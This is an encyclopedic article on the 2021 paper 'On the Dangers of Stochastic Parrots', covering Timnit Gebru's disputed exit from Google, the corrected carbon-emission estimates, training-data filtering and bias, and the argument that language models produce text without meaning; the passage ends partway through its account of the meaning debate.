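# The 2021 paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots": its arguments, the dispute at Google and its influence

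## How the paper was written and Google's demand that it be withdrawn

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?* is a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the risks of large language models, the kind of software that now runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. It was already famous when they presented it in March 2021 at FAccT, the Association for Computing Machinery's Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. Gebru and Mitchell had led a team at Google that studied the ethics of AI, and in November 2020 the company told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Her employment ended two weeks later. Google said she had resigned, and she said Google had fired her.

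### Language models in 2020

A language model is a system trained to predict pieces of text from the text around them. Given the words "the cat sat on the", the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, high for "mat" and low for "theorem". To write a passage, the software picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the process. Some models, such as BERT, instead predict a missing word from the text on both sides of it. The idea of a language model goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon in 1949, and engineers used such models in speech recognition and translation systems from the 1980s.

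The model's predictions depend on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A model's size is usually measured by how many parameters it has. During training, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text through the model and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the parameters to improve the predictions. Using the finished model is called inference.

Older language models looked back only a few words. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the Transformer, a type of neural network that handles much longer stretches of text and that kept improving as developers made it bigger. It also turned out to be good for more than prediction. Kahn (2020), in *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher may have come down to this*, explains that a large model trained to guess missing words could also answer questions about a text, summarise it or work out whom a pronoun referred to, where earlier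 software had needed separate training for each job. So laboratories built larger ones. Bender and her co-authors list twelve models in their paper, and these six give the trend:

| Model | Developer | Year | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Google | 2019 | 340 million | 16 GB |
| MegatronLM | Nvidia | 2019 | 8.3 billion | 174 GB |
| T-NLG | Microsoft | 2020 | 17 billion | 174 GB |
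| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 175 billion | 570 GB |
| GShard | Google | 2020 | 600 billion | not given |
| Switch-C | Google | 2021 | 1.57 trillion | 745 GB |

From the first row to the last, the number of parameters grows about 4,600-fold and the amount of text about 47-fold. The authors must have added Switch-C after they submitted the paper in the autumn of 2020, so the published version differs slightly from the text that Google's reviewers saw.

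Google had a financial interest in large language models. According to KVIA's *How one employee's exit shook Google and the AI industry*, a CNN Business report, the company began using one in late 2019 to help answer one in ten English-language searches from US users, and about a year later was using one for nearly all English searches. Kahn points out that BERT also ran best on Google's own processors, which other companies could use only by renting time on Google's cloud.

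### The authors and their case

Bender is a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, where McMillan-Major also worked. Gebru earned her doctorate in computer vision at Stanford and joined Google in September 2018. She was known for a study, published that year, of facial recognition software that misidentified dark-skinned women as much as 35% of the time but rarely misidentified white men. She had also co-founded Black in AI, which supports Black researchers in the field. Mitchell had set up Google's Ethical AI team, which had about a dozen people by 2020, and had urged Gebru to come and lead it with her.

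"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" makes three main criticisms of large language models. First, it argues that ever larger models require so much energy and money that only rich institutions can build them, while the communities that climate change hits first are the least likely to benefit. Second, text from the web overrepresents "hegemonic" viewpoints, those of socially dominant groups, and developers gather too much of it for anyone to document. Third, a language model combines word sequences by probability "without any reference to meaning", so its fluent output misleads people into believing there is a speaker behind it. The paper calls such a model a "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means governed by chance.

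### A month of writing

The paper began in September 2020, when Gebru sent Bender a private message on Twitter asking whether she had written anything on the ethics of large language models or could recommend something. Bender hadn't, but within minutes she sent back several ideas, including the carbon emissions from building the models and the hype of people "claiming it's understanding when it isn't". Gebru explained that she was trying to get Google to consider these questions. Bender proposed a joint paper and had an outline within two days. A month later, with help from several colleagues, they submitted the paper to FAccT.

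The authors expected more trouble from other researchers than from Google. Bender told CNN that they thought the work "likely to ruffle some feathers", so they sent the draft to more than 30 people for comment. Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that they chose people who had built large language models, people who worked on bias in them, people who used them, and people likely to disagree with the paper. She said she had also told Google's public relations and policy staff about the project before the writing started, and that in two months they only asked for updates.

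Google approved the paper internally before it was submitted, and Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, signed off on it. According to The Swaddle, her former colleagues later wrote that Google approved the paper in October and withdrew its approval in November.

### The order to retract

On Thursday 19 November, a week before Thanksgiving, a meeting appeared in Gebru's calendar about two and a half hours before it started. Nobody would tell her what it was about. At the meeting, Megan Kacholia, a vice president at Google Research who managed Gebru's manager, told her to retract the paper by 27 November. Gebru asked who had objected, and to what. She eventually learned that her manager could read her the feedback from a "privileged and confidential" document that had gone through the human resources department, but that she would not be told who had written it.

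Gebru spent Thanksgiving Day writing a six-page reply to the criticisms she had been able to gather. She sent it on 27 November, saying she hoped for "further conversation rather than just further orders". Kacholia replied on Monday 30 November, asking her to confirm that she had either retracted the paper or removed the Google employees' names from it.

Gebru then asked to know how the decision was made and who had taken part in it. She also asked for meetings with Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, and another executive about the treatment of researchers. If Google did not meet these conditions, she would talk to her manager about "a last date", according to Alabama Public Radio.

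On the evening of 1 December, Gebru wrote to Brain Women and Allies, an internal mailing list at Google's AI research division. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed the message in full. She was responding to a document in which colleagues lamented that women made up only about 14% of the division's hires that year. She advised them to stop writing such documents "because it doesn't make a difference". She argued that no leader at Google faced consequences for failing to hire women, and that those who spoke up made their own lives worse. She recounted the retraction order as an example of "silencing in the most fundamental way possible", and suggested that her colleagues seek outside pressure on the company, for instance from Congress.

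The next day, 2 December, Kacholia emailed Gebru, who was on vacation, to say that Google could not meet her demands and respected her decision to leave, effective immediately. Kacholia added that parts of the message to the list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Google cut off Gebru's account. She found out from the people who reported to her, and said on Twitter that night that Dean had fired her.

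Dean gave the company's version in an email to staff on 3 December. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper one day before the conference deadline, although Google requires two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. A "cross functional team" then found that it "didn't meet our bar for publication". According to Dean, the paper discussed the environmental cost of large models but disregarded later research showing "much greater efficiencies", and it raised concerns about bias without taking account of recent work on reducing it. He also wrote that Gebru had set a list of demands as her condition for staying, and that Google had accepted her resignation.

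### Resignation or dismissal

Gebru and Google agree that she set the conditions, but she disputes that she resigned. She told Bloomberg, in an interview that NDTV carried, that without more discussion of the paper she would have planned to resign after a transition period. She had proposed to settle a date after her vacation, but Google chose the date itself.

Kacholia's email weakens Google's claim that it merely accepted a resignation, because it gave Gebru's conduct on a mailing list as grounds, and accepting a resignation requires none. Colleagues who protested made the same point. ITPro's *Fired female Google AI scientist claims she was 'constantly dehumanized'* quotes a passage in which they called the resignation story false and the list email a "pretext". Google later said, according to Reuters, that it had accepted and "expedited" the resignation, and most of the disagreement is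 about what "expedited" means. Most likely, Gebru made a conditional offer to leave and Google responded by dismissing her on the spot. However, the emails that Platformer printed do not include her message with the conditions, so readers have to rely on each side's paraphrase of it.

Gebru disputed that the two-week rule was a requirement at all. Her team checked 140 recent Google papers and found that most had been approved within a day of submission. Her team had a stake in the result, but Dean's email has no figures on how often Google enforced the rule. The substance of the review does not look routine either. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google AI researcher in Montreal, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review" (quoted in MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*). It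 is quite possible that the rule existed but was hardly ever enforced. In that case, Dean told the truth about the rule but did not explain why Google applied it to this paper, weeks after Gebru's manager had approved it.

The complaint about missing research has the same problem. MIT Technology Review obtained the draft from Bender and counted 128 references, a long list for such a paper, including several to work on shrinking models and measuring bias. Whether Dean was right about the science is a separate question that depends on the energy and bias research itself. But even if he was, the usual remedy for a missing citation is to add it. Bender said she was "very open" to doing so, and the conference was going to run its own peer review. Gebru had repeatedly asked Kacholia's side whether they wanted her to add or remove a section, but she was told to retract the paper.

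Why Google went so far remains unclear. Kahn points to the commercial stake in language models, but he also notes that OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, then the company's only commercial product, had a substantial section on bias and environmental harm, so the criticisms were already public. Gebru doubted that the paper was the only reason. She had clashed with Google over diversity for two years and had once hired lawyers who threatened to sue it. In August 2020 she had told Bloomberg that Google criticised Black employees who spoke out while holding them up as examples of its commitment to diversity.

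### The protest

Google Walkout for Real Change, a group employees formed in 2018 to protest sexual harassment at the company, posted an open letter supporting Gebru. The signatories wanted Dean and the others involved to explain the decision to the Ethical AI team and the public, and they wanted an "unequivocal commitment to research integrity and academic freedom". They called the termination "an act of retaliation" (KUNC, 2020).

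An early count by DatacenterDynamics found that 415 Google employees and 521 outside supporters had signed. Kahn (2020) reported in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* that the total was above 1,400 by the morning of 4 December, with nearly 600 from Google. On 9 December the total was more than 5,300, with over 2,200 from Google. By 15 December more than 2,600 employees and 4,300 others had signed. The number of employees barely grew after that, and was just under 2,700 in the second week of March 2021.

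Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, promised on 9 December to investigate. In a memo to staff, quoted by Columbia Journalism Review, he accepted responsibility for the fact that a prominent Black woman had "left Google unhappily". Gebru replied that he had apologised for the effect on the company, not for what the company had done to her. A week later Alex Hanna, a researcher on the Ethical AI team, sent Pichai the team's demands. According to Fortune (2020), the team wanted Google to offer Gebru a more senior post than her old one, commit publicly to academic integrity and train managers in racial literacy. It also wanted apologies from Dean and Kacholia. Gebru did not return to Google, and later founded her own research institute, DAIR.

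VentureBeat (2020) reported that some computer scientists outside the company had begun refusing to review Google's AI papers for conferences. Reviewers are volunteers, so they could easily refuse, and doing so could hurt Google because it was then the largest contributor to AI conferences in the world. Nine members of Congress wrote to Google for an explanation, according to alphabetworkers in *Continued repercussions from Google's firing of Dr. Timnit Gebru*. In early March 2021 FAccT suspended its sponsorship agreement with Google, which had helped fund the conference every year since it began in 2018. Gebru is one of the conference's founders, but a co-chair of the FAccT network said she had no part in the decision.

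### "Sensitive topics" and the dismissal of Mitchell

On 23 December 2020, Dave and Dastin of Reuters reported that Google had added a "sensitive topics" step to its research review that year. It required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before taking up any of dozens of subjects, including face analysis, China, the oil industry, religion, and bias in Google's own services. Three employees said the policy had started in June.

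Dave and Dastin found at least three cases in which Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. One concerned a paper on recommendation systems, the software that chooses what a YouTube user sees next. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide from the real challenges. In the draft, the authors had warned that such systems could promote disinformation and discriminatory results. In the published version, they wrote that the systems could promote accurate information and fairness, and references to Google products were gone. In another case, researchers had got language models to reproduce personal data and copyrighted text. They removed a discussion of the legal risks after a review that ran to more than 100 emails.

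Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through this procedure. Its report still makes her account more plausible, because it documents Google managers intervening in researchers' conclusions about Google's technology. Gebru had said that public relations and policy staff had also watered down her team's earlier results, and that she had expected the same this time.

Mitchell was one of four staff researchers who told Reuters that Google was starting to interfere with studies of potential harm. She also criticised the company at length on Twitter. In January 2021 Google put her on administrative leave and blocked her email, and on 19 February it dismissed her. Google said she had committed "multiple violations" of its code of conduct, including taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell said she had "no doubt" that the real causes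 were her advocacy on race and gender and her support for Gebru. Both explanations can be true, since a company may enforce a real rule against someone it already wants to dismiss.

Google announced its reforms around the same time. On 18 February it put Marian Croak, a Black vice president with six years at the company, in charge of a new centre for responsible AI, overseeing ten teams, including the Ethical AI team. The next day, hours before Mitchell's dismissal became public, Dean told staff that the review of Gebru's exit was complete and that human resources would now examine "sensitive" departures. The research division also changed how it handles papers. Fudzilla, relaying Reuters, reports that teams were testing a questionnaire to sort projects by risk, that Google planned to introduce it by the end of June 2021, and that most papers would need no extra vetting.

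These measures addressed the confusion over procedure but did little about the grievance behind the protest, which was that executives could stop a paper for reasons they kept secret. Bender said in March that "everything that comes out of Google has a big asterisk next to it".

### The missing names

The published paper lists its fourth author, after Bender, Gebru and McMillan-Major, as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", with a Gmail address and "The Aether" as her institution. This is Margaret Mitchell. The dates on which the authors consulted web pages suggest that they were still working on the text in late January 2021, when Mitchell was still a Google employee. Google had demanded that its employees' names be removed, and the pseudonym presumably met that demand literally while making her identity clear to readers. Google could no longer instruct Gebru, who used her own name and gave Black in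 AI as her affiliation.

Other contributors' names do not appear on the paper. When the dispute broke out, Bender asked journalists not to identify the Google authors for fear of repercussions. Ten months later, in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, the slides for a talk at Northeastern University, Bender (2021) credited the work to seven people, adding Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson to the four named authors. Some press accounts give six. Kahn, for instance, counts Gebru, four other Google scientists and one researcher from the University of Washington, but the university had two, Bender and McMillan-Major. Seven is also consistent with Dean's email, in which he wrote that Gebru had worked with "four fellow Googlers" and some outside collaborators.

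The paper still cites work by the three missing co-authors. Its passage on older people who blog about ageism, whose blogs a web crawler is likely to miss, draws on a study that Díaz co-wrote. The finding that BERT links mentions of disability with negative words comes from Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues.

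## The argument about energy, money and training data

Most of the figures on energy, emissions and money in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" come from one earlier study, *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. In it, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) estimated the electricity use, carbon dioxide emissions and financial cost of several models for natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. Bender and colleagues mainly use two of its findings. Training a large Transformer with neural architecture search emitted 284 tonnes of CO2, while the average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. Such a search also cost $150,000 in computing and improved English-to-German translation by 0.1 BLEU, a score based on a machine translation's overlap with human translations. That gain was tiny compared with the new record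 score of 29.7.

In neural architecture search, software generates many variants of a model's design, trains each for a while and keeps the best. The search behind both numbers, run by Google researchers, tried 15,000 candidates and produced a design they named the Evolved Transformer. Strubell's team estimated that training the large Transformer without a search emitted 87 kg, so nearly all of the 284 tonnes came from the search. The team calculated the figure from running times that others had published, although Bender and colleagues wrote that Strubell's team had trained this model themselves.

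### An 88-fold correction

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, put the actual emissions of the search at 3.2 tonnes. Most of them worked at Google, and they included the people who had run the search, so they knew which machines it had used and where they were.

Strubell's team had multiplied 979 million training steps by 0.00028 hours per step, by eight processors, and by 0.286 pounds of CO2 per processor-hour. That gives 626,155 pounds, or 284 tonnes. Patterson and colleagues accepted the number of steps and changed nearly everything else:

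| Quantity | Strubell's assumption | Actual search | Emissions fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained at each step | large Transformer | base Transformer | 2.3 |
| Examples per step | 32,768, on eight processors | 4,096, on one processor | 8 |
| Processor | Nvidia P100 | Google TPU v2 | 3.3 |
| Data-centre energy per unit of computing energy | 1.58 | 1.10 | 1.4 |
| CO2 per kilowatt-hour | 0.423 kg | 0.431 kg | 0.98 |

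Strubell's team got the model and the number of examples wrong. To save money, Google's researchers had tested candidates on a small stand-in task and scaled up only the winners, but Strubell's team assumed full-size training throughout. Correcting this lowers the estimate to 15.2 tonnes. The other differences were not errors, because Strubell's team had set out to calculate emissions for ordinary graphics processors in an average data centre, and Google had not published how much power its own chips drew. The original estimate was therefore about 19 times the correct figure for the case the team meant to describe, and 88 times what Google actually emitted.

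Patterson and colleagues concede that the necessary details were scattered across the original paper. Dean, who had complained that Bender and colleagues left out research on efficiency, was one of Patterson's co-authors. But the correction came out in April 2021, a month after the conference, so nobody could have cited it in the draft that Google rejected.

The $150,000 estimate still holds, although it is the top of a range that starts at $44,000. Strubell's team based it on 32,623 hours of Google's TPU chips, almost exactly the running time that Patterson and colleagues used. Bender and colleagues set this cost beside the figure of 284 tonnes, but the two numbers describe different hardware. On the processors used for the 284-tonne estimate, the search would have cost between $0.9 million and $3.2 million.

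An architecture search was also an odd example, since developers don't run one for every model they train. Google reused the Evolved Transformer in a chatbot called Meena, and Patterson estimated that the better design cut the chatbot's emissions by 48.5 tonnes, about 15 times what the search had emitted.

However, Patterson and colleagues' estimate for GPT-3, the kind of model the paper was about, supports Bender's case. Using information from OpenAI and assuming the average US electricity mix, they calculated that training it took 1,287 megawatt-hours and emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. That is nearly twice the disputed figure and about 110 times an average person's yearly emissions. Bender and colleagues were roughly right about the scale of emissions from the largest training runs, but the example they used was wrong by a factor of 88.

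### Who pays and who gains

Strubell's team found a better example of the financial barrier in the logs of one of their own earlier projects, an ordinary academic language-processing model that took 4,789 training jobs over 172 days. Training the model once would cost $52–175 on rented machines, while the whole project would cost $103,000–350,000. They asked governments to fund shared computing centres, since researchers without money "will simply not be able to execute their ideas". Patterson and colleagues agree that expensive training shuts many researchers out, but stress that anyone can rent time in an efficient data centre.

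Bender and colleagues also ask whether it is fair for people in the Maldives and Sudan to suffer the climate effects of ever larger English models when nobody builds comparable models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. The Maldives may be under water by 2100, and floods in Sudan hit 800,000 people.

The best counterexample is Google's GShard, which translates 100 languages into English. Patterson and colleagues report that it improved translation most for the languages with the least training text, such as Yoruba, and that training it emitted 4.3 tonnes. So a very large model can serve poorer communities with low carbon emissions. But one translation system doesn't show that the benefits of the whole industry go to the people harmed by its emissions, and nobody in Sudan had a say in Google's decision to build GShard. The fairness argument depends on total emissions and on who uses the models,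 and very little on the 284 tonnes.

### Energy per prompt and energy in total

Bender and colleagues discuss inference only briefly, remarking that its cost "might greatly outweigh that of training in the long run". This was already the common view in the industry. Patterson and colleagues cite 2019 estimates by Nvidia and Amazon that inference made up 80–90% of machine-learning work. Both companies sold hardware for inference.

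In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) published the first detailed measurement of AI energy use from inside a large provider. Patterson and Dean were again among the authors. The team metered the machines behind Google's Gemini assistant, counting the AI chips, the ordinary processors and memory beside them, idle machines kept ready for jumps in demand, and cooling and other overhead. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as nine seconds of television. A narrower count like those in earlier studies would have given 0.10 watt-hours. Energy per median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year.

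Outside estimates for other chatbots had ranged from 0.3 watt-hours to almost 7, so Google's figure is low but not implausibly so. It covers only text prompts and excludes training. It is also a median, so it describes a typical prompt and doesn't show how much energy the most demanding ones use. Multiplying it by the number of prompts therefore wouldn't give Gemini's total consumption.

As a rough comparison, answering about 5.4 billion prompts at 0.24 watt-hours each would use as much electricity as training GPT-3 did. A service that handles a billion prompts a day would reach that number in less than a week. Newer models take far more energy to train, so their break-even point comes later, but the remark about inference looks sound for any model with a mass audience.

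Total electricity use has risen even as use per prompt has fallen. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reported in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) that demand from data centres grew by 17% that year. According to Enlit, an energy-industry outlet, the agency's report also found that demand from AI-focused data centres rose by 50%, while world electricity demand rose by 3% and the energy needed for a given AI task was falling at least tenfold a year. If both AI figures are about right, the work done by AI data centres must have grown roughly 15-fold in a year. Some of that growth came from more users and some from heavier use. According to Eco-Business's *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*, generating video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much electricity as a simple chat.

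Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* the IEA projects 950 terawatt-hours, or 3%, by 2030. A forecast reported in IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026) puts demand at 565 terawatt-hours in 2026, but starts from a lower 2025 figure of 447. These totals include other uses of data centres, such as email and banking, so they give only an upper limit on AI's electricity use.

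In 2021 Patterson and colleagues wrote that the "long-feared explosion" in data-centre energy use had not happened, citing a finding that consumption had risen only 6% since 2010 while computing capacity rose 550%. Efficiency gains kept pace with the growth in computing for a decade, but they no longer do. Bender and colleagues were closer to the truth about rising energy use than their critics at Google, although the critics' calculations were more accurate.

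### Whose text reaches the model

Bender and colleagues argue that web text passes through a series of filters before it becomes training data, and that each filter favors people with hegemonic viewpoints.

Training data from the internet overrepresents young people and people from rich countries, because they are more likely to be online. The developer's choice of sites also affects whose writing is included. OpenAI built the training set for GPT-2, its 2019 model, from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of US Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that only 8.8–15% were women or girls. Harassment narrows the group further. The paper cites research on Twitter users who received death threats and then had their own accounts suspended, while the accounts that threatened them stayed up.

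Developers apply the last filter when they clean the data. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained software to pick out web pages that resemble Wikipedia, books and the pages Reddit users link to, which extends Reddit users' tastes to a much larger collection. Google cleaned its Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) by deleting every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them about sex. Bender and colleagues predicted that the list would suppress writing by and for LGBTQ people, because it includes words such as "twink" that gay men use about themselves.

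The paper concludes that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in the training data than in the population. This inference is the weak point of the argument, because the paper gives figures on who takes part in websites but does not measure the views themselves. Reddit's users also chose which pages went into GPT-2's training data, but did not necessarily write them.

The prediction about the blocklist was easier to test. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 without the list and examined what it had removed. Their study was not fully independent of *Stochastic Parrots*, because the team included Mitchell and William Agnew, whom *Stochastic Parrots* credits with the observation about "twink". The blocklist had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents (8%) but 21% of the text, because longer documents are more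 likely to contain a listed word.

When Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 deleted documents by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law and politics. Of the identity terms they checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. They also read 50 deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" ones were neither offensive nor sexual.

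Dodge and colleagues also used software to estimate the dialect of each text. The blocklist had deleted 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. They advise developers not to use blocklists.

Judging by their numbers, the blocklist was also probably not the main reason for the imbalance. African American English made up 0.07% of the documents in the finished C4, and restoring the 42% that the blocklist removed would raise that only to about 0.11%. Nearly all of the shortfall arose earlier, from who writes web pages and in what style, or from the other filters. (The dialect software was trained on tweets, and it probably classes most formal prose as White-aligned regardless of who wrote it.) The pages were also unevenly spread by country. Servers in the United States hosted 51% of them,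 and servers in India hosted only 3.4% as many as those in the US, although companies often host pages far from the people who write them.

### Bias in the resulting models

Dodge and colleagues also looked for a link between the text and a model's behaviour. They tested a model trained on C4 with 294,000 questions that required a choice between people of two ethnicities, such as which of two women was a bad driver. Its answers were more favourable to "Jewish" and less favourable to "Arab" than to almost any other group. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally charged words near "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was smaller in articles from the New York Times and absent in those from Al Jazeera. This fits the claim in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" that models pick up bias from their sources, but Dodge and colleagues say they did not establish the cause.

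Since then developers have trained chatbots to avoid prejudiced answers, and the crude failures of 2020 have become rarer, but subtler ones persist. Bai and colleagues, writing in the journal PNAS in 2025, adapted psychological tests of implicit association for eight models that showed little bias when asked directly. The models still made stereotyped associations, such as women with the humanities and men with science. An and colleagues, writing in PNAS Nexus the same year, had models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. Women got higher scores than equally qualified men, and Black men got lower ones.

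The résumé result supports the paper's claim that bias can affect combinations of race and gender in ways that neither predicts alone. It complicates the claim that models reproduce the outlook of dominant groups, because a model that only did this should not have favoured women. Developers' later training may have overcorrected. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the newest ones.

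### Value-lock and documentation debt

Social movements change how people talk. As Black Lives Matter grew, for example, Wikipedia's editors wrote about police shootings faster and in more detail, and went back to expand articles on earlier cases. A model trained before such a change keeps the older descriptions, and software built on it continues to spread them. Bender and colleagues called this "value-lock". They doubted that even large corporations could afford to retrain their models fully and often enough to keep up.

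That doubt has not held up well. The leading developers now release new models several times a year, and chatbots can search the web for recent text while they answer. But a new release is often an existing model with further training, and even a model trained from scratch learns mostly from old pages. Dodge and colleagues estimated that 92% of C4's pages were less than ten years old, but text from across a decade can still contain outdated attitudes. The paper's other caveat holds up better. Movements that the press ignores or distorts leave little good text for a model to learn from, however often it is retrained.

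"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" uses the term "documentation debt" for the problem of datasets that are undocumented and too large to document afterwards. It recommends budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much text as that budget covers. The C4 dataset is a partial counterexample, because Dodge and colleagues documented its 156 billion words and word fragments after the fact. They found that its largest single source was Google's patent site, which includes machine-translated patents, and that it contained answers to some of the tests researchers use to grade models. They could not record who had written the text, and they could do the work only because Google had published instructions for recreating C4. OpenAI never released the data for GPT-3, so secrecy was a bigger obstacle than size for outsiders who wanted to document it.

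AI companies have since become more secretive. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores them out of 100 each year on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. But since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, including the web domains from which they took the most text. Such a summary would let readers see something like the patent finding, but they would need the deleted documents to repeat the blocklist test.

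### Is size the problem?

Yoav Goldberg, an Israeli computer scientist who works on language, agreed with most of the paper but thought it had the wrong title. Goldberg (2021) argued in *A criticism of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots"* that none of the paper's concerns is really about size, because a small model can also waste energy, learn from bad data and produce racist text. He feared that people would conclude that small models are safe.

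A larger model can take less electricity to train than a smaller one. GShard has more than three times as many parameters as GPT-3, but training it took about one fifty-fifth of the electricity, because it uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each piece of text. Models of very different sizes can also be trained on the same data. The paper lists two models that Google trained on the same 745 GB of text, one with 11 billion parameters and the other with 1.57 trillion, so both were exposed to any prejudice in that text.

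Gebru replied that "size" included the size of the training data. Goldberg answered that the paper shows only that a large dataset isn't automatically diverse, and never explains why one could be too large. He overlooked the explanation based on documentation debt. People can check only so much text, so anything added beyond that goes unexamined. In a comment on Goldberg's piece, a reader named Mark made a similar point about the models. Researchers could work through a language model with 100 parameters by brute force, but the largest ones need several expensive processors just to run, which discourages outsiders from studying their biases.

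Goldberg also objected that Bender and colleagues wanted models to reflect the world as they thought it should be. He pointed out that a model trained on text without slurs cannot recognise abuse. But Bender and colleagues had criticised C4's blocklist for deleting text in which people reclaim slurs, so the two sides were closer on what belongs in the training data than they appeared. They disagreed mostly about what a model should be allowed to produce.

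## The argument that language models produce text without meaning

The energy use and bias of a language model depend partly on how its developers build it. The claim behind the name "stochastic parrot" does not. Bender and colleagues argue that a system that learns only from text cannot learn what the text means, however well anyone builds it. They take most of the reasoning from *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), which Bender wrote with the computational linguist Alexander Koller. (NLU is short for natural language understanding.) The reasoning in the two papers goes like this:

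1. A language pairs forms with meanings. Form is the observable side, such as spellings and word order.
2. The meaning of an utterance is the speaker's communicative intent, and that intent is about something outside language.
3. A language model's training data contains only forms.
4. Forms alone do not reveal which meanings they go with.
5. A model trained only on forms therefore cannot learn meaning, no matter how much text it processes.
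6. If such a model does well on a test of understanding, it has found a way to pass by manipulating form.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents. To understand an expression is to recover the intent that the speaker paired with it. If someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns an actual window. A language model's training data contains billions of expressions but no intents. Whether this prevents the model from learning meaning depends mostly on whether it can infer intents from text alone, and text might contain enough clues to work out at least some of them.

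### The octopus

Bender and Koller defend that step with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands. They find telegraphs left by earlier visitors and chat over an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns, and after listening for a long time it can predict how B will answer A. One day the octopus gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

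The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks how it turned out. The octopus does not know what a coconut or a rope is and could not build the catapult. But it has noticed the kind of praise B sends after such messages, so it sends similar praise, and A may well be satisfied. Finally, an angry bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks for help making a weapon. The octopus has no similar exchange to adapt and cannot work out what anyone could do with sticks, so it cannot help.

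The bear attack is a weaker test than it looks, because the octopus had heard only two people talking, while today's chatbots are trained on a web with many pages about bear attacks. They answer A's message with sensible advice. Bender and Koller could reply that repeating other people's advice is not understanding. But the story was supposed to describe a situation in which the lack of meaning would show, and it no longer does that for a model trained on the web.

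### What BERT had learned

Bender and colleagues also cited two experimental studies to support their claim that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when language models do well on tests of understanding. One of these, *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019), examined a test in which software reads a claim and a reason and picks which of two statements, called warrants, connects them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

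BERT got 77% of the items right in its best run, while people without training averaged about 80%. This was surprising because nobody had given BERT the background knowledge about monopolies and search engines that such items require. Niven and Kao found that single words in the warrants often indicated the correct answer. In 64% of the items, only one of the two warrants contained the word "not", and that warrant was correct 61% of the time. Words such as "is" and "do" were also predictive. BERT still scored up to 71% when it received only the warrants, without the rest of the argument.

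To remove these cues, Niven and Kao added a copy of each item with the claim reversed, which made the other warrant correct. Each warrant was then right once and wrong once, so its wording no longer helped predict the answer. BERT's best score fell to 53% and its average to 50%, the same as guessing.

This is convincing evidence that BERT passed the test without understanding the arguments, but much weaker evidence about language models in general. Niven and Kao had only 1,210 examples for adapting BERT to the task, and one model's use of a shortcut in one test doesn't show that every model relies on shortcuts in every test.

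### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that words get their meaning from the things they refer to. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" have meaning although nobody can point to either. The meaning of "postage stamp" doesn't depend on any particular kind of object. A country could make its stamps out of clear glass, or sell and track them entirely online, and people would still recognise them as stamps because they pay for them to have letters delivered. Piantadosi and Hill's view, called conceptual role theory, is that a concept's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts, which for a stamp include payment, letters and delivery.

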